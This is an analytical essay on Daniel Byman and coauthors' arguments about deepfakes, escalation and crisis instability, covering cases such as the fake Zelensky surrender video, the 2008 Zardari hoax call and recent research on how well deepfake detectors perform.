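# Daniel Byman on deepfakes, escalation and crisis instability between states

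## What have Byman and his coauthors argued about deepfakes and war?

Daniel Byman is a scholar of terrorism and irregular war who teaches at Georgetown University and directs a program on warfare and terrorism at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Since January 2023, he and his coauthors have published a series of reports and articles about how fabricated video and audio could affect conflicts between states.

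V.S. Subrahmanian and Chongyang Gao provide the technical knowledge in these texts. Subrahmanian is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who has worked on AI for national security for more than three decades, and Gao is a doctoral student in computer science there. Chris Meserole, who worked on foreign policy and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was a coauthor in 2023. Daniel Linna, who teaches in Northwestern's law and engineering schools, joined in 2024, when the group turned to international law.

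A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to appear to record something that did not happen. The name combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning that made such recordings possible. Escalation is a step that makes a conflict more violent or wider, whether or not anyone intended it. Crisis instability means that leaders in a crisis have strong reasons to act first because waiting looks dangerous. Suppose two hostile neighbours have moved their air forces to bases near the border, and each believes that a surprise raid would destroy the other's planes on the ground. Neither may want a war, but each has a reason to strike first, and a false report that enemy bombers are taking on fuel might be enough to start one.

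Byman and his coauthors offer a list of things a deepfake could do in wartime, an argument about why the technology changes an old practice, and a real case to start from. They offer no theory of crises. They mention escalation only in passing, usually as one risk among several, so a reader has to piece together their account of it from scattered remarks.

### The fake surrender of March 2022

The Brookings report *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) opens with a video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appears to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Byman and his coauthors call it the first high-profile use of a deepfake during an armed conflict.

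The report dates the video to March 2, 2022, about two weeks too early. *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, dates it to March 16, and the metadata of a copy on the messaging platform Telegram shows that the file was created that day. The mistake probably came from an article the report cites, Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022), which opens with March 2 as the day Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communication warned that a fake surrender video might be coming. The correction matters a little for the argument because those two weeks of warning are part of why the fake failed.

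On March 16 hackers broke into a news broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24. In the scrolling text at the bottom of the screen, they posted messages in Zelensky's name that urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and claimed he had fled Kyiv. According to the channel's statement, which appears in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), "enemy hackers" had also broken into a website named "Today". The deepfake video, about a minute long, made the same appeal. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared it, users of the Russian social network VKontakte spread it further, and copies reached Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

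Within minutes of the station announcing the hack, Zelensky posted a video of himself, called the fake a childish provocation and said that Ukraine would not lay down its arms. The large American platforms removed the fake. It was also badly made. The figure hardly moved, the face did not match the body, and viewers noticed that the accent was wrong. The Brookings report first describes his tone as matching his other messages, but later uses the video as an example of a clumsy fake. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works on deepfakes, told the American radio network NPR (*Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*, 2022) that the earlier warnings and the quick denial had slowed the fake's spread in the West. The denial was less effective in Russia, where DFRLab found commenters guessing that Zelensky had posted the surrender video in desperation and then changed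 his mind.

The video's origin is less certain than the later texts suggest. Wired reported at the time that both the maker and the motive were unclear. The Brookings report nonetheless calls it Russia's video, and Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian (2023), in *The Deepfake Dangers Ahead*, an essay for The Wall Street Journal, state as fact that Russia released it. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a report for CSIS, write more cautiously that people widely believe Russia was responsible for this and similar fakes, which fits the evidence better.

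The video offers useful but limited support for the argument. Somebody did try to stop an army with a fabricated order during a war, but a government that had prepared for the attempt defeated it within hours, and none of the press accounts mentions a soldier who obeyed. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian defense technology, told Wired that a more professional video, released early in a more successful advance on Kyiv, could have caused a lot of confusion. Byman and his coauthors share that worry, but this case can't show whether it is justified.

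### From the threat to the temptation, and back

Byman and his coauthors argued in a January 2023 Brookings report that the public had focused on deepfakes as propaganda and overlooked their likely use in targeted military and intelligence operations. They say armed forces should assume that any rival can produce convincing audio and video of any official, commander or soldier. The possible uses they list include issuing false orders, starting quarrels between allies and creating pretexts for war. They also expect democracies to be tempted to use deepfakes, and recommend that several agencies review any proposal before a government goes ahead.

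The Wall Street Journal essay, published on February 24, 2023, adapts the report for general readers and puts more emphasis on volume. It mainly argues that the scale, speed and realism of fabricated material could overwhelm the armies and intelligence services that have to guard against it. It cites a study that counted fewer than 10,000 deepfakes detected online as of 2018, and says the number online by 2023 was "almost certainly in the millions". The number surely grew a lot, but the comparison is loose because the first figure counts only deepfakes that had been found, while the second is a guess at how many existed. The essay also argues against copying China, whose new rules ban "disseminating fake news", because such a ban lets the state decide what is true.

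By May 2023 the four Brookings authors had turned from how enemies might use deepfakes to how the United States might use them. In *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, an article for the national security publication Lawfare, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue for the review in more detail. They worry particularly about retaliation. If a government uses a deepfake, another state could retaliate, but so could a militant group or a private person with a laptop, because making deepfakes is now "a commodity that anyone can use".

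For a CSIS report published on March 12, 2024, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian wrote five hypothetical cases in which a democracy might want to use a deepfake, including a stolen election, a coming genocide and a neighbour's planned invasion. They put the cases to six people with experience in defense, intelligence, industry, law and policy research. They conclude that democratic governments should in general not use deepfakes, though rare circumstances might deserve serious thought. In *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, a shorter Lawfare article from May 9, 2024, they explain that using deepfakes could damage a government's credibility. A government caught lying about a foreign general may find that its own citizens no longer believe it about vaccines.

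The meaning of "deepfake" shifted. The Lawfare article of May 2023 ties deepfakes to false information or malicious intent, but then says that most are harmless. The CSIS report uses a neutral definition because it considers whether good governments might have good reasons to use them. One of its "beneficial" examples is a malaria campaign in which the footballer David Beckham appears to speak several foreign languages. The report also extends the word to fake design documents that a company plants in its own files to fool thieves. Such documents raise few of the problems that a deepfake of a president does, and the general conclusions of the 2024 texts are really about recordings of people and events.

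Foreign Policy published Byman's article *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* on March 18, 2026, a little over two weeks into the American and Israeli war on Iran. The article mainly argues that deepfakes are now a normal part of war, and that the contest over what people believe will be "nearly as consequential as the fighting itself". Fake videos of huge explosions in Tel Aviv and of missiles hitting American warships had drawn millions of views. Another fake clip showed girls playing at a school just before a real American strike that killed at least 175 people. Citing Cyabra, a company that tracks influence campaigns, the article attributes the effort to Iran and argues that Tehran wanted to raise morale at home, win sympathy abroad and weaken support for the war in the United States and Israel.

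That is a strong claim, and it fits a little awkwardly with the 2023 report that began the series. In that report, Byman and his coauthors argued that the attention to propaganda was hiding more targeted military uses. The fakes in the 2026 article are mostly propaganda aimed at large audiences. This doesn't show that the earlier prediction was wrong, since a fake recording slipped to a general or an intelligence service would be much harder for outsiders to see. But most of the evidence so far is about propaganda, which Byman and his coauthors at first thought was getting too much attention.

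### What they think has changed

Byman and his coauthors do not claim that wartime deception is new. In their Brookings report, they recall that Octavian used poetry and coins to portray Mark Antony as a philandering drunk, and that American intelligence once sent East Germany's trading partners forged letters from the East German trade ministry saying it could take no more orders. The East Germans recognised the forgery at once, but they still had to write to every customer because they did not know which ones had received it.

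Byman gave his clearest account of what better fakes add on the day the CSIS report came out, when the Lawfare editor Eugenia Lostri interviewed him, Linna and Subrahmanian for a podcast. *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that crude fakes and ordinary edited photographs already do a good deal of damage, so it isn't obvious that better fakes add much. Byman agreed that the main harm would be a general loss of trust. But he thought realism still matters because in some cases people will believe what they see, perhaps only for a day or three, and that may be when it counts. He said that people could often spot a deepfake with the naked eye a few years earlier, but that deepfakes were improving every week.

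The other two changes he named are scale and the number of actors. Deepfakes don't require the painstaking work by a few specialists that Cold War forgeries did, so one actor can make a great many, and many more actors can make them. Byman added that, for Americans in particular, information operations used to happen "over there", but now a fake meant for a foreign public may reach people at home the next day.

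Lostri also asked why deepfakes should have a separate review process when other kinds of disinformation do similar harm. Byman called this an excellent point and agreed that the process could cover any deliberate falsehood. He favored starting with deepfakes because they are relatively new and potentially powerful, and because they could do unusual damage to Americans' faith in their own government. Deepfakes are thus presented as new in degree, which depends on how convincing, cheap and common they become. Byman and his coauthors give some figures on how cheap and how common they are.

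The 2023 report describes making deepfakes with a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs that train against each other. One generates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The first uses the results to improve its next attempt, and the process stops when neither program gets any better. Much of the code is public. Byman and his coauthors estimated that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning could make deepfake videos at scale on a computing cluster that "may cost no more than $10,000". Researchers at Northwestern had built a demonstration system, TREAD, from open-source code and used it to make a dead Islamic State figure appear to speak the words of Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad.

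The $10,000 covered only equipment. A forger also needed the skill to run it and enough recordings of the target, though Byman and his coauthors estimated that a government could usually gather the recordings within days. They thought the greatest danger for the time being came from states that had the technical capacity, such as Russia, or could hire it, such as Saudi Arabia.

By 2026 much of the skill had become unnecessary. A user could type a description, say of three drones leaving a ship and flying toward a city, and get a video of it. According to the Foreign Policy article, a single software-sharing platform, Hugging Face, had more than 93,000 models that turn text into images, 1,000 that turn text into video and 4,000 that turn text into speech. These counts are rough because such platforms list many variants of the same underlying models, and the number of tools is a poor guide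 to how good the best ones are. But the counts do show that access is no longer much of an obstacle, even for a state with modest means.

In the Brookings report, Byman and his coauthors warn that deepfakes "will often fail", however cheap and plentiful they are, and that even those people believe are genuine will rarely be "magic policy bullets". They cite the historian Thomas Rid, who found that influence campaigns sometimes work and sometimes don't, and they expect audiences to grow more sceptical as people learn what the technology can do. The Wall Street Journal essay, published a month later, is otherwise close to the report but omits this warning.

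Byman and his coauthors take little comfort in scepticism, however. Soldiers who have learned to distrust video may hesitate over a real order. Politicians gain what the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes exist. On this view, a deepfake can do harm both when people believe it and when they have stopped believing anything. That may well be right, but it makes the argument harder to test, because a fake that fooled nobody is no longer clear evidence against it.

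## How could a fabricated recording start or widen a war?

In their 2023 Brookings report, Byman and colleagues list eight uses for deepfakes in conflict, but they don't rank them or ask which ones could start a war. A fake could start one in three ways, which differ mainly in who has to believe it. A government that wants a pretext has to convince its own public and perhaps some foreign governments. A forger who wants to deceive a commander or a president has to convince only that person. Voters or allies who believe a fake can also push a leader toward a step the leader would rather not take.

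### A pretext for a war already chosen

A government that wants to fight can stage an attack on itself, or publish fake evidence that its enemy is planning one, and then strike before outsiders can check. Byman and his coauthors suggest that realistic fake audio or video could appear to reveal an enemy's invasion plan, making a first strike look like self-defense. Their main precedent is the false flag, an act staged so that someone else gets the blame.

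On August 31, 1939, SS officers in Polish uniforms seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short anti-German message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a farmer known to sympathise with the Poles. The Gestapo had arrested him the day before and killed him so that his body could serve as evidence of a Polish attack. The SS staged about two dozen such incidents. Germany invaded Poland on September 1, and Hitler cited the border incidents in a speech to the Reichstag.

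The fake justified a war Hitler had already decided to start. In a speech on August 22, he promised to supply a propaganda reason for starting it, "never mind whether it be plausible or not", according to notes in trial records reproduced by PHDN, a French website on the history of the Holocaust. Foreign opinion was sceptical, and Britain and France declared war on Germany two days after the invasion. A flawless video of Polish troops inside the station would hardly have changed Hitler's decision.

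That makes Gleiwitz poor evidence that better fakes would cause more wars. But a convincing fake could matter to a government in a weaker position than Hitler's, which might still need parliament to approve a war, a partner to send troops or a neighbour not to object. A deepfake would also require no uniforms or corpses and leave far fewer witnesses. Much of what historians know about Gleiwitz comes from Alfred Naujocks, the officer who led the raid and later described it in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials.

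Fabricated quotations preceded a diplomatic crisis over Qatar in 2017, though they may not have caused it. On May 24, according to WGBH (2017), government and news websites quoted Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, as praising Iran. Hackers had planted the quotations. *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*, in The Week, reports that Qatar's government said it sent alerts within 45 minutes that the quotations were a hoax. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar anyway.

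Byman and his coauthors describe the episode in one sentence and don't discuss who planted the quotations. In July 2017 The Washington Post, citing American intelligence officials, reported that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the hacking plan on May 23, the day before the quotations appeared. The American officials did not know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else to do it, according to a passage from the Post's story in Mother Jones' *WaPo* (2017). The UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, told an audience in London that the story was untrue, according to the German broadcaster DW.

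If the intelligence was right, the Qatar episode resembles Gleiwitz on a smaller scale. A government that arranged the quotations can't have believed them, so it must have already wanted the quarrel. What Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt knew is less clear. The Mother Jones writer thought Saudi Arabia was almost certainly involved, but that was a guess. If any of the three believed the quotations, the fake helped to widen the dispute. The result was a blockade, not a war, and the hackers achieved it by posting invented quotations on a real news agency's website. The episode suggests that a quick denial does little good when the accusers don't want to hear it.

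In October 2022, after two months of Russian setbacks in Ukraine, Russian state media reported that Kyiv had almost finished a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive laced with radioactive material, and planned to use it to accuse Russia of a nuclear attack, according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*. The political scientist Polina Sinovets thinks Vladimir Putin was using deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a Russian nuclear strike in advance, according to Drollette (2026) in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists issue on disinformation. On her reading, Putin wanted to frighten Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River.

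Analysts interviewed for AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022) saw the claims as an attempt to stoke fear among Ukraine's backers, or simply as a distraction. The United States, France and Britain jointly rejected the claims as false. Russia used no nuclear weapon, though nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether the rejection influenced that. The accusation was only an assertion, which a state that controls its own media can make without a deepfake.

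### A leader who believes the fake

A fake could do the most by itself through deception, because the person who believes it would otherwise have acted differently. The forger picks someone who can give orders without consulting many others, and sends the message at a moment when it sounds plausible. The target acts on it, and the other side then sees real aircraft taking off or real troops moving and responds to them.

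In The Wall Street Journal essay, Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian imagine a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that begins with a deepfake of a Taiwanese naval commander telling his forces to let the Chinese pass unmolested. The video might decide the first hours of the fighting, but Beijing would have ordered the invasion before anyone released it. Most of the false orders in the Brookings report would also help one side win a war already under way, since they tell soldiers to surrender or retreat. Another tells them to launch "nonexistent chemical weapons". Byman and his coauthors don't explain this example, but an army without chemical weapons couldn't obey the order, so the recording would probably be more useful to its enemy as a pretext.

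None of the historical cases in the Brookings report shows a fake deceiving a leader into war. The nearest is Gabon, where the president appeared in a stilted, expressionless video address that may have been a deepfake. His critics questioned whether he was fit to rule, and the military attempted a coup. Byman and his coauthors acknowledge that he may simply have been ill and that uncertainty alone may have caused the turmoil.

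A clearer case comes from 2008 and involved no AI. On the evening of November 28, two days after the attacks on Mumbai began, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and introduced himself as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. Staff would normally have taken a message, checked it with diplomats at the foreign ministry and the high commission, and returned the call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a week later that they had put the caller through without doing any of this. He ignored Zardari's conciliatory language and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the people behind the killings.

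Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert, and fighter jets patrolled with live ammunition. The prime minister returned to the capital at his advisers' urging. Security officials told journalists that India had put its own air force on high alert, and one said Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. A senior official defended the alert, telling Dawn that "it was not possible to take any chances". A diplomat who knew about the phone calls confirmed the newspaper's account to Reuters.

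Condoleezza Rice, then the American secretary of state, called the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he told her he had never spoken to Zardari that day. Tension eased by Saturday evening. On December 1, however, an Indian foreign ministry official told the American embassy that Mukherjee had made the call, and she corrected herself only two days later. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* describes the embassy cables that record the mix-up. A year later Dawn named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had reportedly used a mobile phone in his Karachi prison cell.

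The hoax call changed a military decision in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, though it raised an alert and did not start a war. The claim that the call caused the alert comes largely from Pakistani officials, who had other reasons to fear an Indian strike that weekend. The hoax is still better evidence for Byman's worry than any of the cases in the Brookings report. It also suggests that the failure to verify the call mattered more than the quality of the impersonation, because American staff never put the same man through when he tried to reach Rice.

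In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and used AI to imitate him, including his voice. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. These details come from a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, found no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone.

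The Rubio impostor seems to have wanted information, and nothing suggests an attempt to start a conflict. Baig, a researcher at the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, takes the episode as a reason to worry about officials with access to nuclear controls. That is a large step from an unsuccessful voicemail, but the impostor did contact three foreign ministers. A call like the one to Zardari would need little more than such contact and a moment when the recipient was inclined to believe it.

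### Pressure from publics and allies

A leader who knows that a video is fake may still have to deal with a public or an ally that believes it. During the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, released forged American reports that called for using nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO members. Byman and his coauthors, citing Rid's history, write that the forgeries caused widespread anger. They think deepfakes could provoke similar anger by showing a leader sneering at an ally's dead or laughing about its refugees.

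The forgeries set allies against each other rather than against an enemy, and that kind of anger would normally make an alliance less willing to fight. It could still raise the risk of war if a rival concluded that the alliance would not defend a threatened member, but Byman and his coauthors don't make that argument. Their examples of fakes that push people toward violence are about insurgents and terrorists. One, borrowed from Chesney and Citron, is a video of an American general burning a Koran. Another is a clip of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, insulting Islam, which jihadists could use to recruit.

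A country outside a conflict may spread fakes about it for commercial reasons. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, a US congressional commission asserted that China had circulated fake images of downed Rafales, the French-made fighter jets India flies, to promote its own J-35. Byman's Foreign Policy article repeats the charge as one more sign that deepfakes now accompany every war. Pictures of lost jets could press a government to retaliate whatever the motive for making them, but the article gives no evidence that these images affected a decision in Delhi or Islamabad.

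Byman explains why Tehran aimed its fakes at Iranians, foreigners and the enemy's own citizens during the 2026 Iran war. Before the war Iran's economy was collapsing and the regime had shot thousands of peaceful protesters, so it badly needed to show Iranians pictures of their country hitting back. Foreign audiences might press their governments to urge Washington to stop, and images of dead American soldiers might add to the pressure on Trump at home.

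Most of these aims favor ending the war on better terms for Iran. Byman connects the appeal to foreign audiences with a broader Iranian strategy of widening the war, but he names no government that joined the fighting or chose a target because of a video. Fake victories might make restraint easier, since a regime whose supporters have seen a video of an American carrier sinking has a little less need to attack a real one. They could also make a ceasefire look like a betrayal, though nobody seems to have evidence for either effect.

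The fakes did reach people. *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, by Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues at CSIS, describes two pro-Iranian networks on X whose posts drew more than a billion views in the first month. Alongside fabricated footage, the networks posted invented claims that Iran had shot down a B-2 bomber and captured its crew, and that American casualties had passed 650. But the posts that drew the most engagement blamed the war on a corrupt elite and emphasized its cost to ordinary Americans, which doesn't require a deepfake. Views are also a poor measure of persuasion, and Byman himself says most Americans already opposed the war.

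AI content made up only a small fraction of the false and recycled material in the early days of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, according to a Brookings analysis published during the Iran war. Its author also counted Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X, and found that more than 5,000 had mentioned AI since the Iran war began. Over two months, such notes made up about 7 to 8 percent of all Community Notes, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 American election.

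That is a fivefold rise, but more than nine in ten notes still don't mention AI. The count is also rough, because volunteers may be wrong when they call a video AI-generated, and the search terms included ordinary words such as "bot" and "palm", which probably caught some unrelated notes. Much of the other false footage came from older wars or video games. Such footage is still a cheaper way to mislead a public during a war than a deepfake, though the difference in cost is shrinking.

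### The nuclear warnings

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes much further than Byman in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). She fears that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear state that an enemy's first strike was under way. An American president can order a launch without consulting anyone. American and Russian forces are both ready to launch on warning, meaning as soon as they detect incoming missiles, so a leader would have minutes to decide.

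Officials trying to confirm the warning look at satellite data, but they may also check foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news, where they could come across a fake. A president who had just watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an American ally. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes from his own phone. She also cites a 2023 deepfake that led people to believe Putin had interrupted state television to announce full mobilization, although she mentions no government that reacted to it.

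Her historical case better supports her other concern, that AI software reading sensor data might report an attack that isn't happening. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The case is a weaker reason to fear a video on a president's phone, because a video can't change what radars and satellites detect. American policy also lets the president wait to respond until after a nuclear weapon has struck.

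Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, worries more about the volume of false leads. His article in the Bulletin sketches three hypothetical crises, which the magazine's newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists as Taiwan, a US-North Korea confrontation, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. Analysts in such a crisis would have to treat every plausible false lead as possibly true, with less time for each. In passages republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), Lin contends that synthetic content often affects early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. The dirty bomb affair is a reason to doubt that, since the United States, France and Britain rejected Russia's story within days.

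Byman and his coauthors are more guarded. Their Brookings report mentions nuclear weapons only in the story of the KGB's forgeries, and they temper their expectations of deepfakes because Rid found that influence campaigns have a mixed record. A low success rate is less comforting in a nuclear crisis, where one success might be enough to start a war. But the right person would have to see the fake at the right time, and other evidence would have to support it or be missing. A fake seems more likely to do damage earlier, by putting forces on alert, as the call to Zardari did, so that the next unexplained aircraft movement looks like an attack.

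## Can leaders find out in time what is real?

Condoleezza Rice learned that the call to Zardari was a hoax by asking the man who had supposedly made it. But a video of a missile hitting a ship, or of soldiers crossing a border at night, may show nobody a diplomat could call. Leaders could instead use a detector, software that estimates whether a recording or image is fake. Byman and his coauthors doubt that detectors will be enough, partly because forgers can learn from them and leaders may not have time to use them in a crisis.

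### Why better detectors may help forgers

In 2023 Byman and colleagues thought some detectors worked well. The simplest ones check for mistakes, such as GPS coordinates that a forger forgot to remove from a file. Others examine the border between a face and its background, the traces a camera leaves in its footage, or whether the face's movements match the sound.

Byman and his coauthors doubt that a detector will stay effective once it is in use. A generative adversarial network consists of two programs, one that makes fake images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. A forger who gets hold of a better detector can substitute it for the second program and retrain the first until its fakes pass. When defenders build a new detector, the forger can repeat the process. They compare this to malware, whose writers make small changes whenever security companies learn to recognise it.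 They think detection may eventually become impossible, or need too much computing to work quickly on a large scale.

The essay in The Wall Street Journal adds that governments can employ highly skilled programmers, so their deepfakes will probably be among the hardest to detect. That seems likely, but the deepfake of Zelensky surrendering was clumsy. If Russia made it, then states don't always use their best programmers.

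Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. They learn to do this from real pictures to which programmers have added noise, so the basic method needs no opposing program and has no obvious place to insert a detector. The Brookings report mentions this technology but doesn't discuss how it affects the argument.

A weaker form of the argument is still right. A forger can make a hundred versions of a video, run them through a detector and release the one it rates most genuine, or adjust the generator to get better scores. Both methods require access to the detector, so an intelligence agency that keeps its detector secret has some protection, but a company that sells one to the public does not.

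Defenders can also learn from forgers. BitMind, which sells a deepfake detector, draws on a competition that rewards some participants for making fakes and others for spotting them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested successive versions of the company's video detector on fakes from generators that were missing from an older model's training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936 with later versions.

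Detectors also fail on new generators that nobody has trained to evade them. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, retrained a detector, originally trained on old face-swap videos, on clips from a single recent generator, Tencent's HunyuanVideo. Its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on videos from Google's Veo 3.1 but stayed at about 0.70 on videos from another generator, Kling 3.0. Retraining on a different generator slightly lowered its average AUC.

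Much of the trouble with detecting deepfakes comes from old training data, which defenders can partly fix once they have samples from a new generator. But a government that built its own generator and saved it for a crisis would give them no samples. This is probably a better reason to fear deepfakes made by states than the one Byman and his coauthors give.

### What a 99 percent detector would do

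In November 2022, Intel claimed 96 percent accuracy for the deepfake detector FakeCatcher. In their Wall Street Journal essay, Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian call that impressive but argue that even a detector with 99 percent accuracy would miss too much disinformation.

Detectors can miss fakes, but they can also flag genuine videos as fake. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of 1,000,000 videos are fake, and that a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of the fakes and 99 percent of the genuine videos. It catches 9,900 fakes and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 990,000 genuine videos, which is another 9,900, so only half of the flagged videos are fake.

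Intel's figure gives a worse result if it applies equally to genuine and fake videos. When Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on videos that circulated online in 2024, it caught only 24 percent of the fakes at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the genuine ones.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine videos flagged | Share of flagged videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
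| Right about 99% of both kinds | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Right about 96% of both kinds | 9,600 | 400 | 39,600 | about 20% |
| Catches 24% of fakes, flags 1% of genuine videos | 2,400 | 7,600 | 9,900 | about 20% |

A video that passes the 99 percent detector is very probably genuine, since only about 1 in 9,800 that pass is fake. With the measured figure, about 1 in 130 is fake, compared with 1 in 100 before the test, so a president who heard that a video had passed would have learned almost nothing about whether it was real.

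The example is a better fit for a social media platform that scans everything than for an intelligence agency, which mostly examines videos that someone already suspects are fake. If half of those videos were fake, 99 percent of the ones flagged by the 99 percent accurate detector would be fake. False alarms would then matter less, and the essay's concern about missed fakes would be the right one.

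### How well detectors do outside the laboratory

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. The AUC of freely available detectors, a measure of how well they separate fake material from real, was 45 to 50 percent lower on this collection than on the tests their developers had used. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78 percent of the videos, 89 percent of the audio and 82 percent of the images. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would be right at least 90 percent of the time.

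These figures come from hard cases, because people often submitted recordings they couldn't judge themselves. The audio result may also be inflated, since the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help identify the fakes. The gap between free and commercial software can close quickly. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81 percent on the images by tuning a simple free detector more carefully.

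Political videos are hard to classify even for companies that update their detectors often. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 173 videos, most of them fake, that had circulated on social media. The detectors were right 77, 75 and 45 percent of the time. Calling every video fake would have been right about 81 percent of the time. Several companies that sell detectors advertise accuracy above 98 or 99 percent.

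The tests from 2026 use newer generators, and the results are worse. Shykula and colleagues made 2,420 fake clips of one person speaking, in settings such as official statements and studio interviews. These resemble the fabricated orders and speeches that worry Byman. The best of nine academic detectors had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.90 on an older collection. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes and mistook 24 percent of the genuine clips for fakes, which is better than guessing. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so a longer speech with sound might be easier to recognise as fake.

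Fake crisis footage may be even harder to detect. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each clip to nine video generators, as a forger might take a real photograph of a warship and invent what happened next. On average, seven detectors did little better than chance, whichever generator had made the fakes. The best general-purpose model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 63 percent accuracy across genuine and fake clips.

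Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to videos as people share them on social media. Models trained specifically to recognise AI video caught 46 percent of the fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4 percent afterwards. Lin and colleagues found that extra compression and blurring made little difference, but their videos had already been through social media.

Neither 2026 test included the leading commercial detectors, and nobody outside government knows how well an intelligence agency's own software works. An agency can also compare a video with satellite images and intercepted messages. The test results are a good reason not to trust a detector alone, but they don't show that a well-equipped government would be fooled.

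### The first three days

Byman thought a deepfake might do its damage within one to three days, but he gave those figures only as examples and cited no measurements. The timing has varied a lot in the cases so far. Denials of the Zelensky and Qatar fakes came quickly, while the tension after the Mumbai hoax took about a day to ease. In all three cases, the forger had invented someone's words, and that person could deny them. A fake video of an explosion might be believed for longer because nobody has the same authority to deny it.

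Running a detector is usually quick, but deciding what to do with a doubtful result takes longer. In the 2024 Lawfare podcast, Subrahmanian said that his laboratory had tested existing detection technology and found that it "does not do very well". He favored combining software with trained people and a set procedure, but warned that even this would sometimes give no clear answer. Deepfake-Eval-2024 used roughly this approach, searching for original sources and comparing posts with full-length recordings, and still had to leave out items that could not be classified.

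Some of the best detection tools may also work less well when a video is new. In the test by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest AUC on political videos, 0.85. The researchers suggest that paid chatbots may do well partly because they can search online. That helps once fact-checkers have written about a video, but a leader who sees it in the first hour may find no fact-checks.

In his Foreign Policy article of March 2026, Byman accepts that leaders will sometimes have to decide before anyone has properly checked the images. Waiting can also do harm. According to the Brookings report, while careful analysts check a recording, less careful ones offer an answer, and more people come to believe the fake. News coverage is not a reliable check either, because an official who looks there for confirmation could find the same fake. During the Iran war, AI-made pictures fooled international newsrooms,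 including that of the German broadcaster DW, as its own employees Baig and Kietzmann (2026) admit in *Fact check*.

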